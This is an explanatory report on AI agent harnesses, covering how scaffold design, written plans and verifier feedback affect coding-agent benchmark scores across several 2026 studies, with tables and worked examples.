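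Nadgir and colleagues examined the records and found that the harness had changed how the model worked. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read the answer from an image of a chart in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Answers read from a chart were usually right if the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time if agents had abandoned that code and fallen back on a chart.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found another large gap, this time on general research questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in a simple loop and 84% in a harness with a planner and a rater that reviewed progress. But GPT-5.5's scores differed by at most 6 points across the three harnesses tested. The simple loop had a web browser in place of the other two harnesses' search tool and text editor, so the experiment can't separate the value of planning and review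 from that of the tools.

### How faults and single runs widen the gaps

A benchmark needs software called an adapter to give each harness the task and collect its answer. If the adapter works badly, the harness gets a low score that has little to do with its design. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. That difference is larger than almost any that researchers have attributed to harnesses themselves.

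Smaller faults are common:

- In one CORE-Bench task, links to the data pointed to a folder from another run, so the agent's input folder was empty. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent searched the web instead and submitted a result from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 had the same fault in the same harness, repaired the links and passed.
- METR's scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR noticed only because it read the records of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done unexpectedly badly.
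- In Dan and colleagues' study, Pi and OpenCode supplied a different version of a program called Node from the one that the grader used. This caused 13 attempts to fail.
- A fault in the connection to Anthropic's models ended many of Starace's attempts early. The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 leaves these attempts out. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

In the CORE-Bench example, a stronger model repaired the fault and a weaker response to it failed, so a score can reflect both the quality of the setup and how well the model handles its faults.

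Chance widens the gaps further when researchers run each harness once and report the distance between the best and the worst. If a rerun changes a share *f* of the results on *N* tasks, the standard deviation of a single pass rate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{f}{2N}}$$

On Liu and Han's hard tasks, where *f* = 0.13 and *N* = 45, this is 3.8 points. If three harnesses were equally good and each ran once, the best would beat the worst by about 6 points on average, or about 9 points with five harnesses. Vats and Golev's largest gap, 8 points among three harnesses on 50 tasks, is therefore unremarkable. On the 445 easier tasks, a rerun changed about 7% of results for the one model that Liu and Han reran in every harness. At that rate, three equally good harnesses would be only about 1.5 points apart on average.

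A statistically significant difference between harnesses in one run can disappear when another run is included. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easier tasks, Liu and Han's three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which was significant for that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

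### What a swap leaves unchanged

Harnesses with very different designs do about equally well when the set-up is sound, and faults and chance don't explain why. A likely reason is that all of them already let the model run code, read the errors and try again. Even mini-SWE-agent's command line is enough to run a test suite. Swapping it for Claude Code changes the tools and the instructions, but the model can check its work in both.

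In Dan and colleagues' study, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 spent at least 30% of their time in every harness testing, building and checking code. The odds of success were about twice as high when the agent ran tests after its last edit, controlling for the model, the harness and the length of the run. This correlation doesn't show that the testing caused the success, since agents may find it easier to test work that is going well.

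The idea that this shared access to feedback makes the scores similar is an inference, and one result fits it poorly. When Liu and Han removed the command line from Claude Code, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Opus 5 passed changed by at most one. A strong model may not need to run much code to solve these tasks. It may also have memorized some of the fixes, as OpenAI found leading models had on this benchmark.

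*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines what can happen when a harness gives the agent information it didn't have before. Agents were asked to speed up applications made of many connected services. Averaged over three models and three runs, the harnesses' scores differed by at most 3.3 points, which was not significant, while the best model beat the worst by 12.7 points.

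They then gave one combination, Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code, a tool that measures where an application spends its time. The agent's score rose from an average of 39.4 to 47.7. In a hotel-booking application, the agent had twice fixed the wrong problem after reading the code. With the tool, it measured a delay of 22.2 seconds on one path and about 0.01 seconds on the alternative, and repaired the real fault. The agents could already load-test the application with a script, but the new tool gave much more informative measurements. The researchers did only one run with it, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

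Another reason is that most of these coding tasks fit in one conversation, so a harness gains little from being good at continuing in a new one. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts on the hard tasks in one run ended because the conversation had grown too long. Claude Code and OpenCode, which shorten the conversation, lost at most one this way, but they still failed most of the same tasks. Fan and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of managing context almost vanished as the context window grew.

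Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects harnesses to start mattering once a task would fill roughly a third of the context window. None of these studies tested that threshold. Tasks that take people a long time also don't necessarily require an agent to use much text. The banking tasks took people five hours on average, but the agents finished in about 12 to 30 minutes, and the choice of harness made little difference to their scores.

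The experiments that found large gains on whole applications and games instead added a planner and a separate tester, and usually a larger budget, to an agent that could already run code. The projects also had many features that an agent could forget or leave broken. There is a faint hint of the same effect in Vats and Golev's results. On eight tasks that required writing a new program, OpenHands passed 11 of 16 attempts and the other two harnesses passed 6 each. This could easily be chance, because there were so few tasks and the order was different in several other categories.

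Ready-made harnesses may therefore be nearly interchangeable on tasks of this size, while an external plan and a separate verifier help on much larger ones. Repeated runs support the first claim well, apart from the exceptions for particular models. Fewer experiments support the second, and it is still an inference that task size explains the difference. A direct test would run one harness with and without a plan and a separate verifier on tasks of increasing size, with equal budgets and several reruns. If task size is the explanation, the two versions should score about the same on small tasks and increasingly differ as the work outgrows one conversation. If their scores stay close on large tasks too, much of the advantage on large builds probably came from the extra spending.

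## What does a written plan add, and do stronger models still need it?

A written plan can nearly double the number of tasks solved by a weak model that tends to give up early. For stronger models on tasks that fit in one conversation, a plan barely changes the number solved but often makes the work cheaper. Fan and colleagues found both effects in a separate experiment within their study of context management, where they varied only whether the model had a plan.

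### The same harness with and without a plan

With planning on, the instructions required the model to begin any task of about three or more steps by listing the steps with a tool called update_plan. The model had to keep exactly one step marked as in progress, mark each step as completed once it was done, and resend the whole list whenever anything changed. The list was stored outside the conversation, and the harness added the current version to the model's input before every later turn.

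To turn planning off, the researchers removed the instructions, the reminders, the list and the tool. They kept everything else the same, including the 128,000-token context window and the way the harness shortened old text. The model could still think ahead in its own reasoning, so the experiment measures the value of keeping a written plan, not of planning in general.

Each cell in the table gives the result without the plan, then with it.

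| Model | SWE-bench Verified, solved | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1, solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

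Only the smallest model's gain on SWE-bench Verified was statistically significant. Without a plan, half of its runs on that benchmark lasted five turns or fewer, and 68.6% ended before it had edited any file. With the plan, the median run lasted 40 turns, and 27.8% ended without an edit.

The plan therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping the model working long enough to try a fix, rather than by improving the fixes. Of the runs in which the model edited something, about 43% succeeded without the plan and 35% with it, probably because the additional runs that reached an edit with the plan included harder tasks. A simple instruction to keep going might have had some of the same effect, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

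For the two strongest models, the plan cut costs on SWE-bench Verified by about 30% and changed accuracy by 2 points or less. The median run fell from 108 turns to 74 for the largest Nemotron model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral. Most of the turns saved were repeated checks after the model had edited the code, so the models may have stopped sooner because every item on the list was done. Both models scored slightly lower with the plan on both benchmarks. Some of the skipped checks may have been useful, but the differences are too small to tell with one run per task.

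SWE-bench tasks usually ask for a single fix, so they don't test how well a plan helps an agent keep track of many requirements. The results are good evidence that strong models don't need a to-do list to fix a bug, but much weaker evidence about whether they need one to build a whole application.

### Procedures that models have already learned

Many harnesses also put a standard procedure in the prompt. The procedure for fixing a bug typically has four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and validate the change. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which four models worked with this procedure, without it, or with an altered version.

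Removing the procedure lowered every model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which mostly followed similar steps without instructions. It was larger for two DeepSeek models, which tended to go straight from finding the code to changing it when they didn't have the procedure.

An incomplete procedure could do more harm than none. When the researchers removed only the validation step, GPT-5 mini did much worse because it submitted faulty fixes it would otherwise have caught and repaired. Adding a sensible step could also hurt. An instruction to run the project's existing tests at the start gave DeepSeek-V3 long output to read and distracted it from the bug. Repeating the standard procedure every five steps improved success for all the models, which supports repeating a plan during the task instead of stating it once.

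But stronger models don't always need less written structure. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) gave six models 24 small tasks with three levels of instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 95.8% with a two-line prompt but 58.3% with a four-step process, and all its failures with the longer prompt were answers in the wrong format. Qwen3.5-122B did best with the most detailed instructions. A Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters passed none with the short prompt, 58.3% with the four-step process and 4.2% with the most detailed version. Cho ran each combination only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a harness designer can't infer from a model's size how much structure it needs.

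### A plan that includes its own checks

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a strong model splits the task into subtasks, names the inputs and outputs of each, and writes the checks that each result must pass. A check can be Python code or a written criterion for another model to apply. A cheaper model then does the subtasks without seeing the overall task. If a result still fails after three attempts, the strong model reads the record of the attempts and writes a new plan.

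The researchers compared VeriMAP with single agents and with two simpler planning systems. In all three planning systems, GPT-4.1 wrote the plan and GPT-4o-mini carried it out.

| Set-up | Questions across several documents | Short programs | Harder programs | School maths | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2% | 81.1% | 27.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
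| Plan without checks | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Plan with a general verifier | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VeriMAP | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |

A plan without checks did worse than GPT-4.1 alone on all five sets. On three of them, it also did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone, even though a stronger model had written the plan. On school maths, accuracy fell from 90% to 57%. Checks written by the planner more than reversed these losses, and much of the benefit came from using failed checks to write a better plan. Without replanning, VeriMAP's score fell to 31.1% on the harder programs and 32.0% on olympiad maths.

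One olympiad problem shows what a specific check can add. It asks for a value of *x* that can't satisfy this equation, whatever the value of *a*:

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

Solving for *a* gives a fraction whose denominator is zero when *x* is 2 or −2, so the worker model answered with both. But *x* = −2 makes the equation true for every *a*, so only 2 is correct. The general verifier confirmed that both values make the denominator zero and accepted the answer. VeriMAP's planner had written a check that substitutes each value into the original equation. This check rejected −2, and the worker got the problem right on the next attempt.

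The gain over a strong model working alone was less consistent. On olympiad maths, it was only 0.4 points with GPT-4.1 as the planner but 9.8 points with OpenAI's o3 (58.6% to 68.4%). On short programs, o3 fell from 95.5% alone to 89.0% as VeriMAP's planner, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.4% to 64.6% on the document questions. If a strong model can already do a task, dividing it up for a weaker one can lower accuracy by more than the plan and checks raise it. The checks were also unreliable. On olympiad maths, they accepted wrong answers in 55% of cases, compared with 65% for the general verifier.

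### Planning without a language model

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, moved the planning into ordinary code and measured how much work was left for the language model. They tested this on a version of Battleship in which the player can ask questions as well as fire shots, and some of the information that comes back is wrong.

The simplest program kept track of where the ships might be and always fired at the square most likely to hold one. It won 27 of 54 games. The researchers then added a planner that simulated the possible shots and questions each turn and chose the one that should narrow down the ships' positions most. This version won 40 games, or 74.1%, without calling a language model.

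The most elaborate version let a small language model revise the strategy when the program's predictions had been poor for several turns. It used the language model on 4.3% of turns and won 29 games. The language model may not have caused the lower score, because a version with the same revision system but no language model won only 30, and both versions also had different rules for when to ask questions.

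GPT-5 mini won 42 games without any of this code, so a good enough reasoning model could make up for the missing planner, though it needed a call on every turn. Llama-4-Scout, a large model that doesn't reason before answering, lost all 54 games. Battleship is also unusually easy to plan in code because its rules never change and a program can simulate what each move would reveal. Nobody can write a similar simulation for a request such as "build a music program".

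### How Anthropic took its harness apart

Anthropic's engineers removed parts of their own harness as their models improved. They first removed the context resets, which had been a remedy for "context anxiety". Anthropic described the resets as "dead weight" because Opus 4.5 no longer showed this problem.

Simplifying the later harness, which had a planner, a generator and an evaluator, took more care. Anthropic's Rajasekaran first made radical cuts, but couldn't match the original results or tell which missing parts had mattered, so switched to removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 could build for more than two hours without the sprints, so Rajasekaran removed them and moved the evaluator from the end of each sprint to the end of the build.

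The planner stayed because, without it, the generator started building directly from the short request and produced an application with fewer features. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' finding that a plan didn't help strong models solve more tasks, because a bug report largely determines the size of the job. A one-line request for an application leaves that decision to the agent, and a planner can make it attempt more.

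The $124 music-production program described earlier came from this simplified harness. Rajasekaran asked in one sentence for a "fully featured" program that runs in a browser, and the run took about four hours. The generator planned and tested its work before handing it over, but the evaluator still found that several central features were display-only. Besides the faults already described in moving clips and recording sound, the program had no instrument controls or graphical effect editors. In the next round, the user still couldn't split a clip or drag its edge to change its length.

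The planner's specification had asked for these features, so the evaluator had a basis for rejecting a program that looked finished. After the repairs, Rajasekaran made a short piece of music by asking the program's built-in agent to set the tempo, write a melody and add drums.

This is useful evidence about which parts experienced engineers found they could do without, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic reports no scores or repeated runs for the removals, and the model changed along with the harness. We can't tell, for example, whether Opus 4.6 would have built a better music program if the harness had kept the sprints.

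### How a wrong plan does harm

A mistake in a plan can spread into all the work that depends on it, as *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) shows. The paper, by the same team as *From Plan to Action*, compared two ways for a stronger model to advise a weaker one on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of harder coding tasks. In one, the adviser read a complete earlier attempt and wrote a detailed plan for a new one. In the other, called LivePlan, ordinary code checked for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or a missing test. When it found one, the agent received a short suggestion for its next step, often from the adviser.

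| Model doing the work | No adviser | Detailed new plan | Short corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 18.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.2% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 50.4% | 58.0% |

Detailed plans lowered the success rate of two of the three models. The plans often contained exact line numbers or code that were wrong, and the weaker models tended to follow them anyway. In one case, the adviser told the agent to write a component in a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a fix, on a task it had solved without advice. A bad short suggestion does less damage because the agent soon sees new results and can get different advice.

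Following a correct procedure can also introduce a mistake that affects later steps. In some runs in *From Plan to Action*, a model followed the instruction to reproduce the bug but wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing the code to satisfy that test. Without the procedure, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug, though it may have remembered the fix from training.

Plans also fail because of what they leave out. *LoLBench* (2026), which tested 28 agents on changes to large software systems, attributes more failures to plans that couldn't meet all the requirements than to agents abandoning their plans, which accounted for few. Following the inadequate plans more closely wouldn't have helped.

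### Planning outcomes and allowing changes

One remedy is to plan outcomes instead of methods, as Anthropic instructed its planner to do. If the generator reorganises the code, an entry that names the file and function to change may become wrong, but one such as "a user can restore a deleted note" stays correct.

But a plan can be too general. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warned, "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code." The developer gave the example of a request to stop at a certain point, which should lead the programmer to add a setting for how long to stop. Other developers in the study specified the method when their company had a reason to prefer one of several. So a plan that describes outcomes still has to include any requirements and constraints the agent couldn't reasonably guess.

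A written plan also lets teams look for omissions before building starts. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that writes plans for reproducing research papers. An agent used earlier failures to propose better planning instructions, and a person approved them. The share of first drafts with all the required parts then rose from 37.5% to 95.0%, and the number of plans missing a necessary mechanism with no note of the omission fell from four to zero. The test used the same 40 inputs whose failures had guided the changes, so the improvement on new papers would probably be smaller. It also measured only the plans, not the code that came from them.

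Even careful plans often need changing. *Coding agent harnesses with my-pi* describes a harness, built by the developer Scott Spence, that gives each larger task a written contract covering which files the agent may edit and which checks must pass. An early version locked the whole contract, including the planner's guesses about which files would need changes. In the later version, the agent still can't weaken the safety limits or the protection of the verifier, but the user or planner can amend the plan if they record a reason. They amended 41 of 173 contracts, 91 times in total, sometimes because a test had revealed a missing file and sometimes because the user had clarified the request. Spence mostly used the harness for messy tasks, so these figures reflect how often plans for that kind of work needed revision. He had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the revisions helped.

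Changing the plan may not be enough if the agent has already built on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that after a user corrects an agent, its choice of files and half-finished code can still reflect the old decision. It recommends rewriting the agreed requirements as a single specification and restarting from that, so the agent doesn't have to work out which parts of a long conversation still apply.

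### Will better models absorb the harness?

Rajasekaran favours the prediction that, as models improve, useful harnesses will move to harder tasks that new models can't yet do alone. Rajasekaran also considers the prediction that harnesses will matter less, since developers can wait for the next model to solve some problems by itself.

There is quite strong evidence that, for any fixed task, models need less outside structure as they improve. Context resets and sprints became unnecessary within a few model releases, and the strongest models in Fan and colleagues' experiment fixed bugs about as well without a plan as with one. The leading models of late 2026 are more capable than any of those, so they probably need a to-do list even less for such tasks.

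There is less direct evidence that harnesses will become useful on harder tasks as models improve. The evaluator did find serious gaps in the music program, which Anthropic says was a more ambitious project than Opus 4.5 could build without sprints. Harness-of-Harness also improved games built by GPT-5.5, a stronger model than most of those in the planning experiments. But nobody has tested several generations of models with and without the same harness on increasingly hard tasks, so we don't know whether the benefit shifts to harder tasks or gradually shrinks.

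The two predictions are compatible and may apply to different parts of the harness. A better model may no longer need the parts that correct a bad habit, such as stopping too early. But better reasoning can't replace information the model doesn't have, such as what an earlier session tried or whether a button works when someone clicks it. A stronger model might write notes and run tests without a harness forcing it to, but it would still need somewhere to keep the notes and run the tests. Anthropic designed its hosted agent service on a similar assumption. The service keeps a permanent record of each session and provides a place to run code, while the harness that connects them to the model can be replaced.

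## When does a verifier's feedback help, and when does it mislead?

The same harness can raise an agent's pass rate with one set of tests and lower it with another. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) kept the code-repair agent fixed and changed only who wrote the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent passed 61.2% of the tasks without outside tests, 57.3% with tests written by a copy of its own model, and 65.3% with tests written by a stronger model, GPT-5.6.

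### Separating the test from the repair

An agent's tests can contain the same misreading as its code, so ExecCritic, built by Tao and colleagues, has separate agents write the test and the fix. The test agent sees the bug report and the faulty code, but no attempted fix. It submits a new test, the exact command to run it, and a short statement of the behaviour the test checks and the other readings of the report that the agent rejected. The agent may submit up to five times. The harness runs each submitted test on the faulty code and freezes the first valid one that fails as it should.

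The *repair agent* writes its first fix without a test. The harness then runs the frozen test and submits the fix if it passes. Otherwise, the repair agent sees the test's output, but not its code, and can revise the fix up to five times. It can't change the test, but it can submit a fix that still fails if it judges the test to be wrong. If the test agent never produced a usable test, the harness submits the first fix.

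A test that fails on the faulty code may still be wrong, since a test that demands the wrong behaviour would fail too. Tao and colleagues therefore also ran each test on the benchmark's reference fix, where a good test should pass. In the evaluation, they used this check only to measure the tests' quality, and the repair agent received both good and bad tests.

### How good the tests have to be

Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights. The researchers also trained a version of it for each job. The second column below shows how often the test agent wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix. The other two columns show the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three runs.

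| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Oracle feedback | | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The drop below the no-test rate must come from tests that rejected correct fixes, which the repair agent then broke. Tests that are too lenient can't cause it, because when a test passes a wrong fix, the harness submits the same fix it would have submitted without the test. The 3.9-point drop in the pass rate means the agent broke about 20 more of the 500 tasks than it repaired.

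Test feedback starts to help more than it misleads when somewhere between 22% and 62% of the tests are valid. Beyond that point, better tests brought smaller gains. GPT-5.6 produced valid tests far more often than the trained Qwen agent, but its tests raised the pass rate by only about one point more than the Qwen agent's did.

With both agents trained, the system passed 72.6% of the tasks without a stronger model or oracle feedback, 11.4 points more than the original agent. About 7 of those points came from training the repair agent, which passed 68.3% without using any tests, and about 4 came from the tests. Tao and colleagues point out that the full system also uses more compute, because it has to write the tests and revise the fixes. The revisions were fairly short, averaging 13 extra turns in the runs that needed them.

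The test agent first learned from 5,000 example runs by another model, which raised its share of valid tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. It then wrote tests of its own and was rewarded for those that rejected the faulty code, accepted the reference fix and distinguished other correct fixes from incorrect ones. All the training was on Python. On projects in other languages, 66.7% of its tests were valid for Rust and 58.3% for C++, but only 26.1% for C and 2.4% for Java. A team that has found a verifier reliable on one kind of project therefore needs to measure its reliability again on another.

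### Why a strong model gained so little on harder tasks

GPT-5.6 also benefited from its own tests, but the benefit almost disappeared on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

| Benchmark | No tests | Its own tests | Oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |

Feedback from GPT-5.6's tests achieved about half the gain from oracle feedback on SWE-bench Verified, but only about a seventeenth on Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that the tests covered too little. The test agent writes its test for one behaviour, but a typical Pro task has three hidden tests that the fix must turn from failing to passing, compared with one on Verified. The average is about 14 on Pro and 3 on Verified. A single good test can confirm that one part of a large change works while leaving the rest unchecked. The two benchmarks also differ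 in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The gap between generated tests and oracle feedback probably also overstates how much the generated tests could improve. OpenAI found that some hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified require details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name. Oracle feedback can reveal these details, but a test agent working from the report has no way to determine them.

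A verifier can identify an error that the agent cannot repair. Without tests, the untrained Qwen agent failed 38.8% of the tasks, and even with oracle feedback it solved only about a fifth of those. With the same feedback, GPT-5.6 solved nearly half of the tasks it had failed on that benchmark.

### How a failing test leads to a repair

One successful repair was in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Issue 14765 required the code to reject an argument called `real_apps` if it had the wrong type. The repair agent's first fix checked the type only if `real_apps` counted as true. Python treats an empty list as false, so the fix didn't check empty lists.

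The frozen test gave the code an empty list and expected an error, but none occurred, so the test failed. The repair agent then changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`, which skips the check only when there is no value at all, and the new version passed. The first fix would have looked right to anyone who tried it with a non-empty list.

In another case, the agent turned to a different file after seeing a test's output. Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, was splitting the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma. The agent's first fix changed an unrelated part of the program. The test showed that the text still came out as `str) name (dict(str,)` instead of `name (dict(str, str))`, and the agent traced the fault to the code that split the text. After two rounds of revision, the fix passed the benchmark's hidden tests, although the agent had left its unnecessary first edit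 in place.

Tao and colleagues chose these cases because the feedback worked, so the cases don't show how often it does. In both cases, the output gave the agent a specific result that its first fix got wrong.

### What the message has to contain

How much a failure message helps depends on what it includes. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested this with VeriHarness, a harness in which ordinary code decides whether to accept the model's answer. Two small models planned moves in 50 simple text adventure games, with up to four model calls per game.

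In one game, a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. The simplest version of the verifier's feedback identified the command by number and marked it as inadmissible. A second version gave the location and the rejected command, "open chest". The fullest version also listed 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including taking the spork from the chest. With that list, the model wrote a new plan and won.

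| Feedback after a failure | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, games won | Llama-3.1-8B, games won |
|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the alternatives to the message rather than putting it into a strict format. More retries didn't help without better information. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight didn't change the results with the original error message, and the two models still won 4 and 2 games. With the full message, one model went from 11 wins to 12 and the other from 9 to 11.

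These models were small and the games needed only two steps, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger tasks. The list also made the problem easier, because the model could choose from a dozen legal commands instead of inventing one. A test suite can't list all the correct ways to repair a program, so the nearest equivalent is to report the expected result next to the actual one, as the Sphinx test did.

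A verifier's feedback can't help with a fault the verifier misses. Ray and Goyal also gave Qwen 15 short programming tasks with one visible test each. Qwen's first answer to each task passed the visible test, so it received no feedback, but one of those answers failed the hidden tests.

Larger models also benefit from detailed feedback. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models plan missions for groups of machines such as trucks, drones and robot arms. A separate program then tried to find movements that would carry out the plan and satisfy its constraints. The table shows how often the final result satisfied the user's request, over 140 runs per cell.

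| When the program couldn't carry out the plan | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run ended | 54.3% | 42.1% | 50.0% |
| The model learned only that an error had occurred | 63.6% | 65.0% | 58.6% |
| The model received a detailed report | 87.9% | 76.4% | 81.4% |

For GPT-5 and Qwen3.7-Plus, the details in the feedback added more than twice as much as the chance to try again. In one mission, two trucks had to reach their destinations within 20 seconds while staying at least a metre apart. In the first plan, both trucks took direct routes and reached the point where the routes crossed at the same moment. The verifier's report included the broken rule and the two movements responsible, so the model sent one truck on a detour. The detour was too long for the deadline, but after a second report the model found routes that met both requirements.

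Detailed feedback also led to a new kind of mistake. After a report of a collision, a model sometimes sent the trucks one after the other, although the user had asked for them to move in parallel. The verifier accepted the new plan because it was safe and feasible, and the formal requirements it checked came from the model itself. Dai and colleagues counted these runs as failures. A precise report on one requirement can lead the agent to give up another that the verifier doesn't check, so it is worth also comparing the final result with the original request.

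### Self-checks, pass or fail, and full reports

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) compared four amounts of feedback on the same five tasks. In each task, an agent wrote software for a small controller, such as one that fills and drains a tank, from a plain-English description. The researchers ran the software in a simulator and judged it with hidden tests.

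In the first setting, the agent had one submission and no tools for testing its work. In the second, it could build, run and test its software as often as it liked before submitting once. In the third, it could submit repeatedly but learned only whether the software had passed. In the fourth, it could also submit repeatedly, and it received details of the hidden tests that failed (oracle feedback). Each cell gives the number of passes in 15 runs.

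| Model | One try | Self-checking | Pass or fail | Oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, out of 105 | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

Most of the differences within a row could be due to chance. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that 15 runs per cell are enough to reliably detect only differences of about seven passes or more. The totals are clearer, but they come from only five tasks.

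Letting the agents test their own work added only two passes in 105 attempts. Running more tests didn't make up for writing poor ones. Qwen3.5-9B ran its own tests about 38 times per attempt and passed 2 of 15, while GPT-5.4 ran them fewer than three times and passed 14.

The tank task shows how an agent's own tests can mislead it. The pump must turn on when the level falls below 30 and off when it rises above 80. Between those levels, it must stay as it was, and it must turn off if the sensor sends nothing for more than a second. An agent might test a low level and a high level, see both work, and submit a controller that does the wrong thing between them.

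Part of the gain in the last two settings came from being able to submit again. Both allowed repeated submissions within the same hour, so comparing pass-or-fail feedback with oracle feedback isolates the value of the oracle's extra detail. That detail added eight passes, half of them from Qwen3.5-9B.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which wrote harmful tests in ExecCritic, gained nothing from checking itself on the controller tasks but passed more than twice as often with oracle feedback. In both studies, it repaired more of its mistakes when it received reliable tests than when it wrote its own. GPT-5.4 had little room to improve in any setting, and the smallest Qwen model failed every time, so outside feedback helped the models in between most.

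### Is feedback better than another try?

The ExecCritic experiments don't compare returning an error for repair with using the same budget for a fresh attempt, so some of any apparent gain from feedback may come from trying again.

Early research gave reason to doubt that feedback helps. In papers that first appeared in 2023 and 2024, Olausson and colleagues studied models that repaired their own code, and Stechly and colleagues studied models that checked their own reasoning and plans. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results as showing that, with equal budgets, asking the model for new answers worked about as well as showing it its errors. One possible reason is that a model repairing an answer tends to keep its original approach, while a fresh attempt may begin with a better one. The tasks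 were deterministic, meaning that the same answer always had the same result, and the models were much weaker than current ones.

Arya and colleagues found the opposite on a task that involved chance. A robot that sometimes slips sideways has to visit three goals on a map in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. A model writes a list of rules for choosing the robot's moves, and the rules should also work on unseen maps. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates whether the rules meet every safety and success requirement in the worst case.

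When the rules fail, the feedback lists the situations that most often lead to failure, the rule responsible, and the risk of each possible move, but never the best move. In one case, the only move a rule allowed was downward, and it had a 15% chance of ending in a collision. The model added a condition that excluded such moves, which made the rule safer on every map.

On new maps with randomly placed obstacles, the rules met the requirements 91.3% of the time when the model received feedback and 77.0% when it started afresh each time. Both versions used about 56 calls to the model, though the feedback version probably processed more text because its prompts included the earlier attempts. The model's first set of rules reached 76.2%, so repeated fresh starts added only 0.8 percentage points.

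The advantage of feedback was less certain on other tasks. On three groups of maps with a regular layout, the version with feedback succeeded 89.4% of the time and the version without it 75.0%, but the results varied widely, and Arya and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage only for the random maps. On short games of Pac-Man, the success rates were 66.7% with feedback and 33.3% without it, and neither version ever succeeded on long games. Both versions always succeeded on a task based on a Mars rover.

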